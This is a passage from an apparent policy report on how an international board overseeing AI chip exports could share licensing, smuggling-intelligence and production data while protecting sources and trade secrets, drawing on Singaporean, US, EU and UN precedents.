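| Chip location reports | Operators, exporters, sometimes the licensing government | Operators and the host state | As soon as the chips move | How many chips are unaccounted for |
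| Diversion intelligence | Intelligence services, police, customs | Sources, investigations, wrongly accused firms | Weeks for a route, years for a source | Yes, at least the conclusion and its basis |
| Capacity data | Makers of chips, memory, packaging and machines | Those firms and their home states | Months for output, years for expansion plans | Totals, if it sets production limits |
| Allocation data | Chip designers, distributors, large buyers | Buyers and sellers | Two or three quarters | Yes, if it hears complaints about unfair access |
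| Manufacturing know-how | Makers of chips and machines | Those firms and supplier states | Years | No |
| Data-centre sites and security | Operators, host governments | Operators, the host state, people nearby | Decades for a site; until someone changes it for security | Totals by country |

Serial numbers are sensitive because inspectors rely on them. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replicas with copied labels and serial-number stickers to deceive inspectors. A leaked list of genuine numbers would make such a fraud easier.

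The speed at which information goes stale determines whether waiting makes it safe to share. If the harm from a leak halves every h months, then after t months the remaining harm is

C × 2^(−t/h)

where C is the harm from an immediate leak. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that h is three months for an order book. After a year the harm has fallen to 1/16, or about 6%, so a board could receive last year's orders at little risk. If h is ten years for the location of a data centre, 93% of the harm is still there after a year, and delay achieves almost nothing.

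### Importing states have secrets too

A board that tracked chips would ask importing states where their chips were. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the operator supply a serial-number inventory and a facility layout or rack map before an inspection, documents that would help a saboteur as well as an honest inspector.

The danger of attack is real. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) discusses how states might stop a rival's dangerous AI project by attacking data centres, through methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to "potential kinetic strikes", and recommends building AI infrastructure far from population centres. In early March 2026, during the fighting in the Gulf, Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The attackers probably needed little confidential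 information, because large commercial data centres are difficult to hide. A government cluster in an ordinary office block is easier to hide, and its owner would lose much more by declaring it.

Even a country's total chip count, without addresses, can reveal a national programme. Suppose a country declares 20,000 advanced chips, and its commercial data centres are publicly known to contain 12,000. Anyone can ask what the remaining 8,000 are for. They might be used for weather forecasting or code-breaking, but the government would have to explain their use or arouse suspicion.

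Commercially sensitive information can also be diplomatically sensitive. Malaysia plans a law that would make data centres disclose their electricity consumption and the number of graphics processors (the chips used for AI) they import. It would cover only processors subject to US export controls. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) quotes an analyst, Royce Tan, who points out that most operators are bound by confidentiality agreements with clients. He wants a secure reporting channel that would identify the affected plants without exposing commercially sensitive information. Industry estimates in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* suggest that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Malaysia has reason to be careful with a full customer list, because it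 would show Washington how much Malaysia could lose from a stricter rule.

### What US law allows

The main American provision is section 4820(h) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its text, in govinfo's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, covers licence applications, licensing decisions, evidence from investigations, and other information the government collects in running the controls. Officials must withhold this information from public disclosure unless the Secretary of Commerce determines that releasing it is in the national interest.

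The clause bars public disclosure but has no express rule on foreign governments or international bodies. On a permissive reading, BIS could give a file to a board that promised to keep it secret, because this would not be public disclosure. The protected categories support that reading because they include information "obtained or furnished in connection with any international agreement", so Congress evidently expected the government to furnish some. On a cautious reading, the section specifies access for Congress, its audit office and other federal agencies, and anyone else needs the Secretary's determination. The permissive reading fits the words better, but a careful official would probably ask for the determination anyway, especially if some board members were likely to leak.

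The national-interest exception is flexible but gives a board little to rely on. The clause lists no criteria, so one Secretary could approve a release and a successor could refuse the same release. An importing state could not base its own enforcement on information that might stop arriving.

Congress can decide in advance whether officials may share companies' confidential information with an international body, as it did for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The US law that carries out the treaty protects this information, but OpenJurist's *22 USC 6744* shows an exception for the treaty's Technical Secretariat, so American officials don't have to argue about whether the secretariat counts as the public. A chip board would benefit from a similar clause, though Congress would have to pass it.

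Export filings are separately protected as confidential, and agencies may use them only for official purposes that the Secretary of Commerce authorises, according to CustomsMobile's *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information*. The list that Malaysia wants might come from these filings or from licences, and the Secretary has some control over both. Nvidia could also supply a list from its own sales records, because section 4820(h) restricts only what the government releases. However, Nvidia's contracts with customers might forbid this, and it would not know every final buyer.

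Diversion intelligence is harder to release. Section 4820 requires federal officials to pass relevant information to the enforcement agencies, but only as far as is consistent with protecting intelligence and law-enforcement sources and methods. An executive order reproduced by govinfo makes a federal coordination centre the conduit between police and intelligence agencies. If American agencies must withhold sources from one another, they will also withhold them from a board.

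### How the European Union shares licensing data

EU law goes further by requiring national authorities to take steps to cooperate directly and exchange information, as EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls* explains. These authorities still issue the licences under Regulation 2021/821, which controls exports of dual-use items (goods with both civil and military uses). Article 23 of the regulation lists what they may exchange, including licensing data, enforcement results, and details of sensitive end users and suspicious buyers. The authorities must take account of the legal protection of personal, commercial and national-security information. EU Monitor describes the secure electronic system that the European Commission built for these exchanges.

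The EU's sanctions on Russia use the same exchange system. National authorities tell one another and the Commission which authorisations they have granted or denied. They also share applications they have received if they suspect that a company is applying in one country after another until one approves, under the article reproduced by Better Regulation. Recipients may use the information only for the purpose they requested it for, and must protect confidential material under EU and national law.

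The EU's system for sharing export licence refusals is probably the closest existing model for handling a broadened board's licensing files. The Netherlands makes the world's most advanced chipmaking machines. Many other EU members make neither such machines nor advanced chips, but their officials can learn when the Dutch refuse a licence. The system works partly because its secrecy rules bind the governments that receive the information, and the EU's Court of Justice can hear a case against a government that ignores them. The IAEA's confidentiality rules, by contrast, bind its staff but not its member states.

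Sharing information outside the Union is possible but needs a separate basis. The regulation provides for dialogues with other countries that can include exchanges of information, but it does not require anyone to share files. According to a Commission report on EU Monitor, the Commission also built a secure tool for the British authority that licenses exports from Northern Ireland, where the EU regulation still applies because Britain accepted it in the Brexit settlement. An importing state on a chip board might have to accept similar rules before it could receive European licensing data.

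### Laws that protect company secrets

Licensing laws cover information that governments hold, but capacity data and know-how mostly belong to companies, and the most important of these companies are in a few places. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. The table shows the main laws in the four supplier states outside the US.

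| Where | What the law restricts | How a board could still receive the information |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Firms need approval, or must notify the government first, before transferring a "national core technology" abroad. Public bodies may not disclose information about one if this could harm national security or the economy | With government approval, after a finding that disclosure would do no harm |
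| Taiwan | The National Security Act punishes unauthorised disclosure of trade secrets in "national core key technologies" for the benefit of a foreign state, with up to 12 years in prison when the beneficiary is China or a hostile force | With the owner's authorisation, plus any export permit |
| Japan | Trade-secret law punishes wrongful disclosure, and officials need permission to reveal official secrets. Exports of listed technology need a licence | A 2024 law on economic-security secrets allows transfers to foreign governments and international organisations that protect them equally well |
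| Netherlands | The Trade Secrets Protection Act forbids disclosure without the owner's consent | With consent, or where EU or national law requires or permits disclosure |

None of these laws bans sharing outright. South Korea's comes closest, because a public body would have to conclude that disclosure was harmless before sending a board anything about, for example, advanced memory production. Japan's 2024 law is the most useful precedent, since it names international organisations as possible recipients and sets the condition they must meet. A secretariat with good security might meet that condition, but a board that sent papers to dozens of ministries probably would not.

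Taiwan's diplomatic status is a bigger obstacle than its law. Most states don't recognise Taiwan as a country, and it has no seat in the United Nations, so a board open only to recognised states would exclude the place where most advanced chips are made. TSMC could still authorise the release of its own figures, but they would go to a body in which its government had no vote.

Showing someone know-how can itself be an export. Under US rules, letting a company's foreign employee in the United States read controlled technology counts as an export to that employee's country. A multinational secretariat would therefore need licences for some of its staff. A board has no use for recipes and machine settings, so it should avoid collecting them.

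### Groupings that already bring suppliers and buyers together

The oldest relevant grouping is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, including some chipmaking equipment. Its members include the Netherlands and Japan, as well as importing states such as Mexico and South Africa. Members notify one another when they refuse to license certain sensitive exports to non-members, and they treat these notices as privileged diplomatic communications. But the arrangement has no inspectors, and Russia's membership gives Western governments a reason to share little about how they catch smugglers. Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates are not members.

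Pax Silica is newer and focuses on AI. The United States launched it in December 2025 with Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel to strengthen technology supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). By September 2026 the State Department's website listed 24 signatories. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* adds that the founding declaration does not appear to bind them as a treaty would, and that press reports describe Taiwan as a "participating non-signatory". Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* lists the Netherlands, Germany, Panama, Kazakhstan and Costa Rica among the countries that joined in 2026. The group therefore already includes both supplier and importing states.

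On 15 November 2026 ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints in full. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They called the protection of sensitive technologies a shared endeavour, reaffirmed the importance of cooperating on enforcement, and proposed five working groups, including one on supply chains and one on security. They also said that unauthorised exposure of data flowing through their infrastructure could cause significant harm. The declaration contains no procedure for exchanging information, no classification scheme and no rule on who may read what.

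It doesn't create much trust over chips either. The day after the declaration, Washington released the rule that requires licences, with some exceptions, for advanced chips going to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Under the same rule, Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorised" and will face disruption unless they already have approved status. Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Israel had all just signed as "aligned partners". Of the four South-East Asian countries in the rule, only Singapore had joined Pax Silica by September, so Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand would not have taken part even if its working groups had begun to share files.

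### What outsiders already know

Secrecy rules matter less for facts that outsiders can work out. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates chip ownership from public evidence and catalogues large data centres using permits, company documents and satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's figures, which the table shows along with the percentages calculated from them.

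| What Epoch AI could establish | Frontier AI chips | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide total | 20.2 million | 100% |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China, without a named owner | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other owners, including small companies and unknowns | 3.36 million | 17% |
| In catalogued data centres | about 3 million | 15% |

The last row overlaps with the others because a chip can have both a known owner and a known site. Outsiders know who owns most of the chips but can place only about one in seven in a particular building. Epoch AI's search covered only large sites, so a government with more money and better satellites could place many more. The figures are estimates and don't include what the owners have ordered for next year.

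A board would therefore gain little by classifying the approximate chip holdings of the largest cloud companies or the existence of their biggest data centres. An importing state likewise reveals little by declaring a well-known data centre, although the layout of its racks and the routine of its guards are still worth protecting.

Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. About 760 H100s, the American licensing threshold, would need less than one megawatt. A data centre with 9,000 H100s could provide almost twelve times the threshold to a Chinese company and still be too small for satellites to detect reliably. A board would need the customer records that the operator has promised to keep confidential, or a tip from someone who had seen them, to learn of it.

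## Sharing intelligence on chip smuggling with importing states

A tip about smuggled chips is of little use until someone can search the warehouse, which is often in an importing state. A broadened board would include both the state that has the tip and the state whose police can act on it, along with others that have no part in the case but will vote on the response. The best evidence on how these states might share intelligence comes from recent criminal cases in South-East Asia and from two international bodies whose members shared evidence of evasion without trusting one another.

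### How the chips go missing

The simplest way to smuggle chips is to lie about who will use them. In Singapore, prosecutors allege that three officers of the Aperia group told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers the group was buying. The alleged lies ran from November 2023 to February 2025 (Singapore Police Force, *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges*, 2026). The servers went on to Malaysia. The transactions were worth $390 million (Reuters, *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions*, 2025). The group's former chief executive, Alan Wei, and the Aperia companies are contesting all the charges (Alkhatib, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026).

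Resale then adds more companies to the supply chain. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) describes charges against a director linked to two other firms, which allegedly bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026) places the purchases between May 2024 and February 2025, or about one transaction a week. The authorities have said only that servers in the case may contain Nvidia chips. If each of the 917 servers held eight chips, as AI servers commonly do, the total would be about 7,300.

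An American indictment of March 2026 describes a larger scheme, in which a South-East Asian company that prosecutors did not name bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. The servers were then allegedly repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China, according to The Online Citizen's *Fourth individual charged in Singapore over fraud conspiracy linked to Nvidia chips* (2026). The three defendants, who include a co-founder of Super Micro but not the company itself, are the men accused of staging fake servers for inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald add that one of them allegedly attended an inspection posing as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm.

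Each firm in such a chain has invoices only from the firm before it and to the firm after it. Governments see about as little of the chain. Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, told reporters in March 2025 that "we have no visibility beyond our borders" (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025).

### The transit state as partner and risk

A transit state is an importing state through which chips pass on their way somewhere else. Its police have powers there that no foreign agency has. In the Aperia case, Singapore's police seized about S$1 million in bank accounts and barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million. But when US agents went to check on a cloud company in Singapore in June 2025, they needed the company's consent. Avellar and Grunewald think tracing chips through foreign companies may be impractical without formal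 agreements between governments, because it requires access to company records and perhaps inspections abroad.

The transit state's laws determine what its police can do with a tip. Singapore does not enforce another country's unilateral export controls, so proof that a server reached China is not enough for a charge in Singapore. The police also have to show that somebody lied or broke some other Singaporean law. They need to know what the buyer told the supplier, what destination the customs form listed, and where the server went. Most of this information is in ordinary business records, many of them abroad, and very little of it would come from spies.

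The transit state is also where a warning could do the most damage. An officer might sell advance notice of a raid, or a politician might pass it to a friend who owns the data centre. A government that earns a lot from data centres may prefer not to investigate them closely. No public evidence shows that an official in Singapore or Malaysia warned a smuggler. Singapore Law Watch's *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* describes a risk from people closer to the suspect. Prosecutors asked the court to keep one man in custody because of a risk of collusion and contaminated evidence, citing the close association between him, his wife and a nominee shareholder.

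Enforcement itself can serve as a warning. A customer can be alerted when a supplier stops selling to it or when the authorities raid a similar firm nearby. Warnings can therefore come from sources other than the transit state's police.

### What Singapore, Malaysia and the United States told each other

The Aperia investigation began with an anonymous tip, which Shanmugam said had not come from any government. Police carried out raids on 26 February 2025, and prosecutors charged three men the next day. Singapore then asked the United States about the suppliers and Malaysia about where the servers had gone. Malaysia assigned its trade ministry, police, customs department and communications regulator to investigate, according to The Vibes' *Nvidia AI chip fraud investigation continues MITI fully cooperates with authorities*. The Standard's *Singapore case against three on AI chip fraud charges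 adjourned* reports that the Singapore court adjourned the case until August 2025 because police needed time to review new documents and get responses from overseas parties.

By November 2026 Singapore had charged five people and six companies. The public record does not show what Malaysia or the United States handed over, or whether the servers stayed in Malaysia.

The US and Singapore both investigated Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company incorporated in Singapore, apparently without sharing information. The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024, after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Singapore's police and customs began investigating in February 2025. The Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s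 Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) states that Singapore first learned of US interest in the company on 24 June 2025, the day US agents came to check on it.

By then, the two inquiries had overlapped for about four months. In March, Shanmugam had publicly invited Washington to share anything it knew. The ministry doesn't mention telling Washington that Megaspeed was one of its own targets, so Singapore may not have shared what it knew either. On the day of the check, Singapore's police interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang, and impounded her passport. Six other people under investigation have not been in Singapore since the inquiry began, though no public evidence shows whether a warning kept any of them away.

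Singapore then asked US authorities for information about Super Micro on 7 July 2025 and repeated the request several times from September, but says it received only limited help. Super Micro disputes part of this. In The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*, the company says that it has engaged with every Singaporean request and that Megaspeed was never its customer.

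In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the server declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly giving them inaccurate information, and she left the country. Press reports in November 2026 said some US officials suspected her of links to Chinese espionage. The suspicion is unproven, and Singapore did not investigate her for espionage. Neither government has disclosed whether Washington shared the suspicion with Singapore.

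Outsiders can only guess why the United States held back. The disclosure dilemma does not explain the delay over Super Micro well, because a supplier's correspondence with its customers reveals no intelligence source. The Justice Department was preparing its own case against the company's co-founder and may have wanted to protect that case. *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026) describes press reports that the Commerce Department's Megaspeed inquiry stalled after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted investigators in August 2025. The two departments reject that account and say the case passed to the Justice Department in the normal way.

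Singapore and the United States eventually published a good deal of information about Megaspeed, but only after a scandal about the company. Singapore issued its chronology on 12 November 2026. The US replied four days later with the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), which said the departments don't usually comment on open investigations but wanted to correct inaccurate information. The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* reports that a Singaporean minister and the US deputy secretary of state had just discussed the facts in Washington and agreed to keep talking. Malaysia has opened an inquiry into whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported hardware, according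 to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

A secretariat that both governments trusted could at least have told each of them, without passing on any evidence, that the other was asking about the same company.

### An invented case: 4,000 accelerators

Suppose a trading firm in an importing state buys 4,000 AI accelerator chips in 500 servers. The board's inspectors visit the data centre named on the order and find 600 of the chips. The other 3,400 have about four and a half times the computing power that triggers the American licensing rule for data centres, but they would fit in a building too small for satellites to pick out reliably.

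A supplier state's file on the firm contains the serial numbers, the importer's name, some bank records, a report from an informant in the firm's warehouse, and an intercepted message arranging for a truck on Thursday. The secretariat, the transit state's police, a small committee of board members, and the full board might each want some of this. The table shows one reasonable way to divide it among them, assuming that national law lets the supplier state release the material and that the transit state's delegate does not sit on the committee.

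| Part of the file | Before a seizure | After a seizure | After trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers | Secretariat. The police send it the numbers they find | Police get the matches, the board gets the count, and customs services and dealers get the missing numbers | Public |
| Importer's name | Secretariat and one police unit | Committee at once, full board when prosecutors bring charges | Public, with the verdict |
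| Bank records | Police learn which bank to ask | Police get full records by formal request, the committee a summary | Whatever came out in court |
| Informant | Secretariat gets the claim, police get an address. Nobody gets the name | No change | No change, unless the informant testifies |
| Intercepted message | A few secretariat officers read it and keep no copy. Police learn the day | Police look for the same message on a seized phone, and the committee sees that copy | The phone copy is public, the interception stays secret |

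The serial numbers become less sensitive after the seizure. Before it, a leaked list would help the firm put convincing labels on dummy servers. The secretariat could match numbers before the raid without showing the police its list. Once inspectors have declared 3,400 chips missing, a dummy with one of those numbers would expose its owner. The smugglers already have the chips and can read the labels, so they would learn only that somebody is looking if the numbers were published. Publication also lets an honest dealer or repair shop recognise a missing chip, although a careful smuggler will change the label.

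The full board should get the importer's name only when prosecutors bring charges, because by then the firm can answer in court. The firm may be guilty, or someone else may have used its name and stolen the goods. If a board had circulated the names of Singapore's suspects in February 2025, every member would have seen the names of people against whom the police later found insufficient evidence.

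The supplier state only needs to tell the police where to look for the bank records. The transit state can obtain the firm's account records from a bank on its own territory, and its courts will accept that copy more readily than one from a foreign intelligence service. The police should freeze the account in the same hour as they enter the warehouse, because freezing it a day early would alert the firm.

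The intercepted message can also become shareable if the police seize the manager's phone and find the message on it. It is then an ordinary exhibit, and the board can read it without learning that anyone intercepted it. Defence lawyers will reasonably ask why the police came to that warehouse on that Thursday. In some countries a judge can order prosecutors to answer, and they may have to drop the case to protect the source. The supplier state should ask whether this could happen before it hands over the tip.

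An informant's identity is the hardest part of the intelligence to protect because the search alone may expose him, even if the file leaves out his name. If only three people knew which warehouse held the chips, all three come under suspicion as soon as the police arrive. The police could make the find look like luck by inspecting twenty warehouses in the same district, but that means nineteen extra inspections.

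### Is it worth telling the police?

The supplier state may still hesitate to tell the transit state's police anything before the raid. A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, helps to separate two risks that are easy to confuse. Let w be the chance that somebody in the transit state warns the smugglers. If nobody does, the police can expect to recover 60% of the missing chips, and if somebody does, 5%. The expected recovery is

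3,400 × [(1 − w) × 0.60 + w × 0.05]

If w is 20%, the expected recovery is 1,666 chips. Suppose the supplier state would recover 10%, or 340 chips, by relying on its own agents without telling the police. Telling the police is then better unless w is above about 91%, so if only the raid is at risk, it is worth telling even a police force that is quite leaky.

Now suppose that the file identifies the informant, that any warning would expose him, and that he would otherwise help to find 5,000 chips in future cases. The calculation leaves out his safety, which nobody should price in chips. Telling the police now pays only if

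3,400 × [(1 − w) × 0.60 + w × 0.05] − 5,000w > 340

which requires w to be below about 25%. The supplier state can therefore afford much more doubt about the police if it removes the informant from the file first. It should seldom have to choose between sending the whole file and sending nothing.

Sharing intelligence later is safer but less useful. The police need the address in time to act on it, but the full board doesn't need any information until afterwards. Even a notice that a case is open in a certain country could prompt smugglers there to move their stock.

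The board can't wait for the verdict either. The first defendants in the Aperia case appeared in court in February 2025, and a hearing for the latest ones is due in January 2027. Waiting for the trial to end would leave the route open, or an innocent country under suspicion, for years. The board would have to act on the information available after the seizure, which every delegation could review: the inspectors' count, the servers in police custody and the transit state's explanation.

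### The UN panel on North Korea

The UN Security Council created a Panel of Experts in 2009 to investigate how North Korea evaded sanctions. Its seven members, later eight, included nationals of Japan, South Korea and all five permanent members of the Council, so American and Chinese experts worked together on reports about Chinese companies. Governments gave the panel material such as satellite photographs and shipping data. The experts compared it with other records and wrote to the companies and countries concerned. A government could ask the panel to attribute its contribution only to "a Member State".

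The panel mostly worked on cases that were already over. When it described how a tanker had passed oil to a North Korean ship at sea, for example, the oil was long gone. This made sharing intelligence easier, because a leak was unlikely to ruin a chance to seize the cargo. But the owner could still learn from a leak which of his ships and companies had attracted attention, and rename them.

The reports went first to a committee of the Council's fifteen members, and journalists regularly obtained them before publication. In 2011, China blocked the release of a report that described suspected missile trade between North Korea and Iran, but the text leaked. In 2018, Russia held up another report and pressed for changes to passages about alleged Russian violations. The panel amended it, and the United States then blocked the amended version. The leaks did some good in both cases by letting the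 public read findings that a government with an interest in them was blocking.

Computer security was a problem too. According to an internal warning that Reuters saw, hackers got into one expert's computer in May 2017 using a carefully personalised message, and they had very detailed insight into the panel's work.

The panel ended because its mandate needed regular renewal, which Russia vetoed on 28 March 2024. Thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained. The mandate expired on 30 April. The sanctions stayed in force, but the UN no longer had a team to investigate violations and publish the evidence. According to the United States and its allies, Russia was itself buying North Korean arms at the time, which gave it good reason to want less scrutiny.

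In October 2024 eleven states set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team: the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, which Moscow would have contested under the old arrangement. Members can presumably share more, since no Russian or Chinese experts take part.

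However, the eleven members don't include any South-East Asian, African or Gulf state. The Security Council had urged every UN member to cooperate with the panel, but it hasn't done so for the new team, which Russia and North Korea call illegitimate. If the team suspects a warehouse in Malaysia, it has to seek cooperation from a government that had no say in its creation. A similar body for chips would be better at gathering evidence than at getting governments to act on it.

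### Refusals in the Wassenaar Arrangement

Wassenaar has survived with Russia as a member, and Al Ramiah and colleagues use it as one of their models for controlling computing power. Its members mainly exchange decisions rather than evidence. They report refusals to export sensitive dual-use items within 60 days, and preferably within 30. Each notice typically gives the item, the quantity, the buyer or end user, and the reason for the refusal. For less sensitive dual-use items, members summarize their refusals twice a year.

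Like the EU's exchange of refusals, this makes it harder for a buyer to shop around unnoticed. A member may still approve an essentially identical sale within three years of another's refusal, but it has to tell the rest. The notices also show which governments approve sales that others refused, which matters to a firm that has lost a sale.

These notices are fairly safe to share even with a distrusted member because the buyer already knows about the refusal. In the invented case, the licensing office writes to the trading firm to refuse its next 4,000 chips, so telling thirty or forty governments adds little to what the smugglers know. The reason for the refusal is more sensitive. Writing "risk of diversion" reveals almost nothing, but writing "a warehouse employee reports that earlier shipments went to China" could get the employee killed. A Western government that knows Moscow will read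 the notice has a strong incentive to give only the vague reason.

A chip board could therefore copy the exchange of refusals without much danger, though this would not find any missing chips. Wassenaar does not currently provide such an exchange for AI chips. Its members have to agree unanimously on what to control, and the American limits on AI chips are national measures that the common list doesn't match. The notices also cover only exports to non-members, so they exclude a refusal to sell to a buyer in Russia, which is a member. Under the same rule, a broadened board would not share refusals to sell to its own importing members, where the transit trade is, so it would have to cover refusals to members as well.

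### Accusations that importing states cannot examine

An accusation of smuggling looks like a pretext to an importing state that can't examine the evidence. A supplier state that wants to keep chips for its own companies or put pressure on a trading partner can claim to have secret evidence of smuggling. The importing state then loses its supply and can't prove its innocence, because it doesn't know which chips or firm the evidence concerns. After the Super Micro indictment, US lawmakers asked the Commerce Department to suspend licences for advanced Nvidia chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam until those countries had robust checks on end users. The company at the centre of the indictment had not been publicly named, yet the proposal would have affected every honest buyer in the four countries.

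Secrecy also lets mistakes go uncorrected. Critics in Washington had pointed to the large sums that Nvidia billed to customers in Singapore. A Singaporean minister replied in February 2025 that products physically delivered there made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, and that the rest of the billing involved no shipments into the country. The figure may be open to dispute, but the Singaporean government was well placed to supply it, and could do so only because the accusation was public.

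Suppliers can reasonably reply that smuggling is already happening and that they have to act quickly. According to the two US departments, by November 2026 American prosecutors had charged seventeen people in six investigations over allegations involving billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. Chips can leave a warehouse overnight, so a licensing office can't hold a hearing before it stops a shipment. Showing the evidence to the accused government may also reveal it to the smugglers. In many cases, an innocent state can clear itself by inviting inspectors to count the chips, which are supposed to be on its territory.

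That reply justifies stopping one shipment at short notice. It is less persuasive for restricting a whole country for years, because the urgency has passed and most of the sources will have moved on or become outdated. The offer to count chips doesn't always help either. Malaysia had to ask Washington who was buying Nvidia chips, so it could not have produced them for inspection.

Requiring the supplier state to disclose its claim, but not the evidence for it, removes much of the conflict between sharing intelligence and protecting sources. An importing state can easily answer a specific claim, such as "This firm received 4,000 accelerators in March, and inspectors found 600," and the claim reveals neither the informant nor the interception behind it. It can't answer a claim as vague as "Chips are being diverted through your country." The UN's sanctions experts worked to a similar standard.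 In 2006, a Security Council working group recommended that, where possible, they show the relevant information to the people they intended to name and give them time to respond.

The European Union's Court of Justice went further in 2013. The EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because the UN had listed him as a supporter of al-Qaeda. The court accepted that security could justify keeping evidence from him, but it held that governments had to produce something to support the reasons they gave. It upheld the earlier ruling in his favour. The case is only an analogy, because nobody has a comparable right to buy a chip, but an importing state could ask for the same minimum of a specific reason and a neutral person who has seen the evidence for it.

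A board could set a deadline for disclosing evidence of diversion. A supplier state could hold a shipment for 60 days without showing anyone its evidence. It would then have to tell the importing state what it alleges and let the secretariat examine the evidence, or stop citing diversion as its reason. The period would have to be long enough for police to carry out a raid, and the secretariat would need the power to extend it if they were still waiting to act. Supplier states would probably resist even this, since they can currently refuse a licence without giving any international body a reason.

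## Sharing data on chip production and allocation

To notice that chips are missing from the world market, somebody has to know how many the factories made, just as inspectors can tell that 3,400 chips are missing from a data centre because they know how many the firm ordered. Six of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared included tracking chip production. But chipmakers guard their production figures, and there are so few chipmakers that adding the figures together hardly disguises what each one makes.

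### What a board would do with the figures

A board can spot a shortage from little more than total capacity and total orders. If factories can make a million accelerators next quarter and customers have ordered 1.5 million, the board can tell that some orders will go unfilled without knowing which firms are involved.

To judge whether an importing state is getting a fair share, the board needs to know what each buyer ordered, when, and for which building. National totals can mislead because customers may order more than they need during a shortage, hoping to end up with enough. For example, a country's firms might order 20,000 chips and receive 8,000, or 40%, while buyers in the supplier states receive 70% of their orders. This would look like discrimination, but if the country's firms had doubled their orders, they would have received 80% of what they needed.

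Checking that output matches declared sales requires the most sensitive data. A plant that starts 10,000 silicon wafers in a quarter, each with room for 60 chips, could make at most 600,000 chips. If 70% of them work, it has 420,000 to sell or store. The firm declares that it sold 380,000 and added 10,000 to its stock, which leaves 30,000 unexplained. But if only 65% work, the plant produced 390,000 working chips and none are missing. The board can't tell which is true without knowing the yield, the share of chips that work, which chipmakers are very reluctant to reveal.

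The board could check the accelerator count against deliveries of high-bandwidth memory. If each accelerator carries eight stacks, 390,000 accelerators use 3.12 million stacks and 420,000 use 3.36 million. The memory makers' delivery records would help to show which count is right, though not conclusively, because packaging ruins some stacks. Collecting these records would also mean that the board held confidential information from a second industry.

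### What others could do with them

A rival that learns a plant's yield can estimate its costs, and so how far its owner could cut prices. A customer that learns the plant is half idle will ask for a discount. If the customer learns that the plant has no spare capacity until summer, it will order early and make the shortage worse.

A hostile state could use the same figures to find the plant that its opponents would find hardest to replace, and then sabotage it or cut off its supplies. Stock levels would show how long those opponents could manage without new chips. A government that expects tighter controls could see how many chips it might be able to buy before they take effect. Allocation data would also reveal who the buyers are.

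### Why totals give firms away

Statistics offices have a similar problem, because they publish output by industry but promise firms not to reveal their individual figures. *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) describes methods for dealing with this, such as publishing a total only if at least three firms contribute to it. With only two, each firm could subtract its own figure from the total to work out the other's.

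A stricter test, the p% rule, also catches totals that reveal a firm's figure approximately. In the version given by sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a total T is unsafe if

T − x1 − x2 < (p/100) × x1

where x1 is the largest contribution and x2 the second-largest. The second-largest firm can make the best guess about the largest one. It subtracts its own output from the total and concludes that its rival makes at most T − x2. That guess is too high by whatever the smaller firms make, which is T − x1 − x2. If the error is less than p% of x1, the guess is too accurate for comfort.

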